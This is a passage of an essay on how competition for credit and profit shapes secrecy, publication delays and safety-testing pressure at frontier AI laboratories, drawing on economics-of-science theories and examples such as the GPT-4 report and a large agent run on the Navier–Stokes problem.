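AI companies increasingly withhold the details that scientists normally need to give credit. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically important papers by six months. One researcher there could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer, the design behind most language models, which Google made public in 2017. A former employee said that being unable to publish was a career killer.

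Frontier AI companies behave like the technologists in Dasgupta and David's theory, who keep findings secret to profit from them. When profit and scientific credit conflict, the company usually chooses profit, and its researchers lose some recognition. If papers were the only source of credit, this would weaken the priority rule inside the laboratories.

Companies get public credit for releasing the best model or solving a famous problem. A company that wants to release first has to finish its safety tests before its rivals do, so each extra week of testing could lose it the lead. A laboratory can avoid that pressure by announcing a result from an unreleased model, but this rewards it for using a powerful new model as early and on as large a scale as it can. OpenAI cited the 10,000 agents it had set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of why research needs strict controls.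 There is no sign that those agents harmed anyone, but rivalry over reputation helped to start the run.

Prestige can't be separated from profit at frontier AI laboratories, because a laboratory's reputation also attracts customers. Hill and Stein could estimate the effect of competition in protein research because structural-genomics groups did similar work with much less interest in priority. Frontier AI laboratories offer no such comparison, since they all want to be first and all sell products or hope to.
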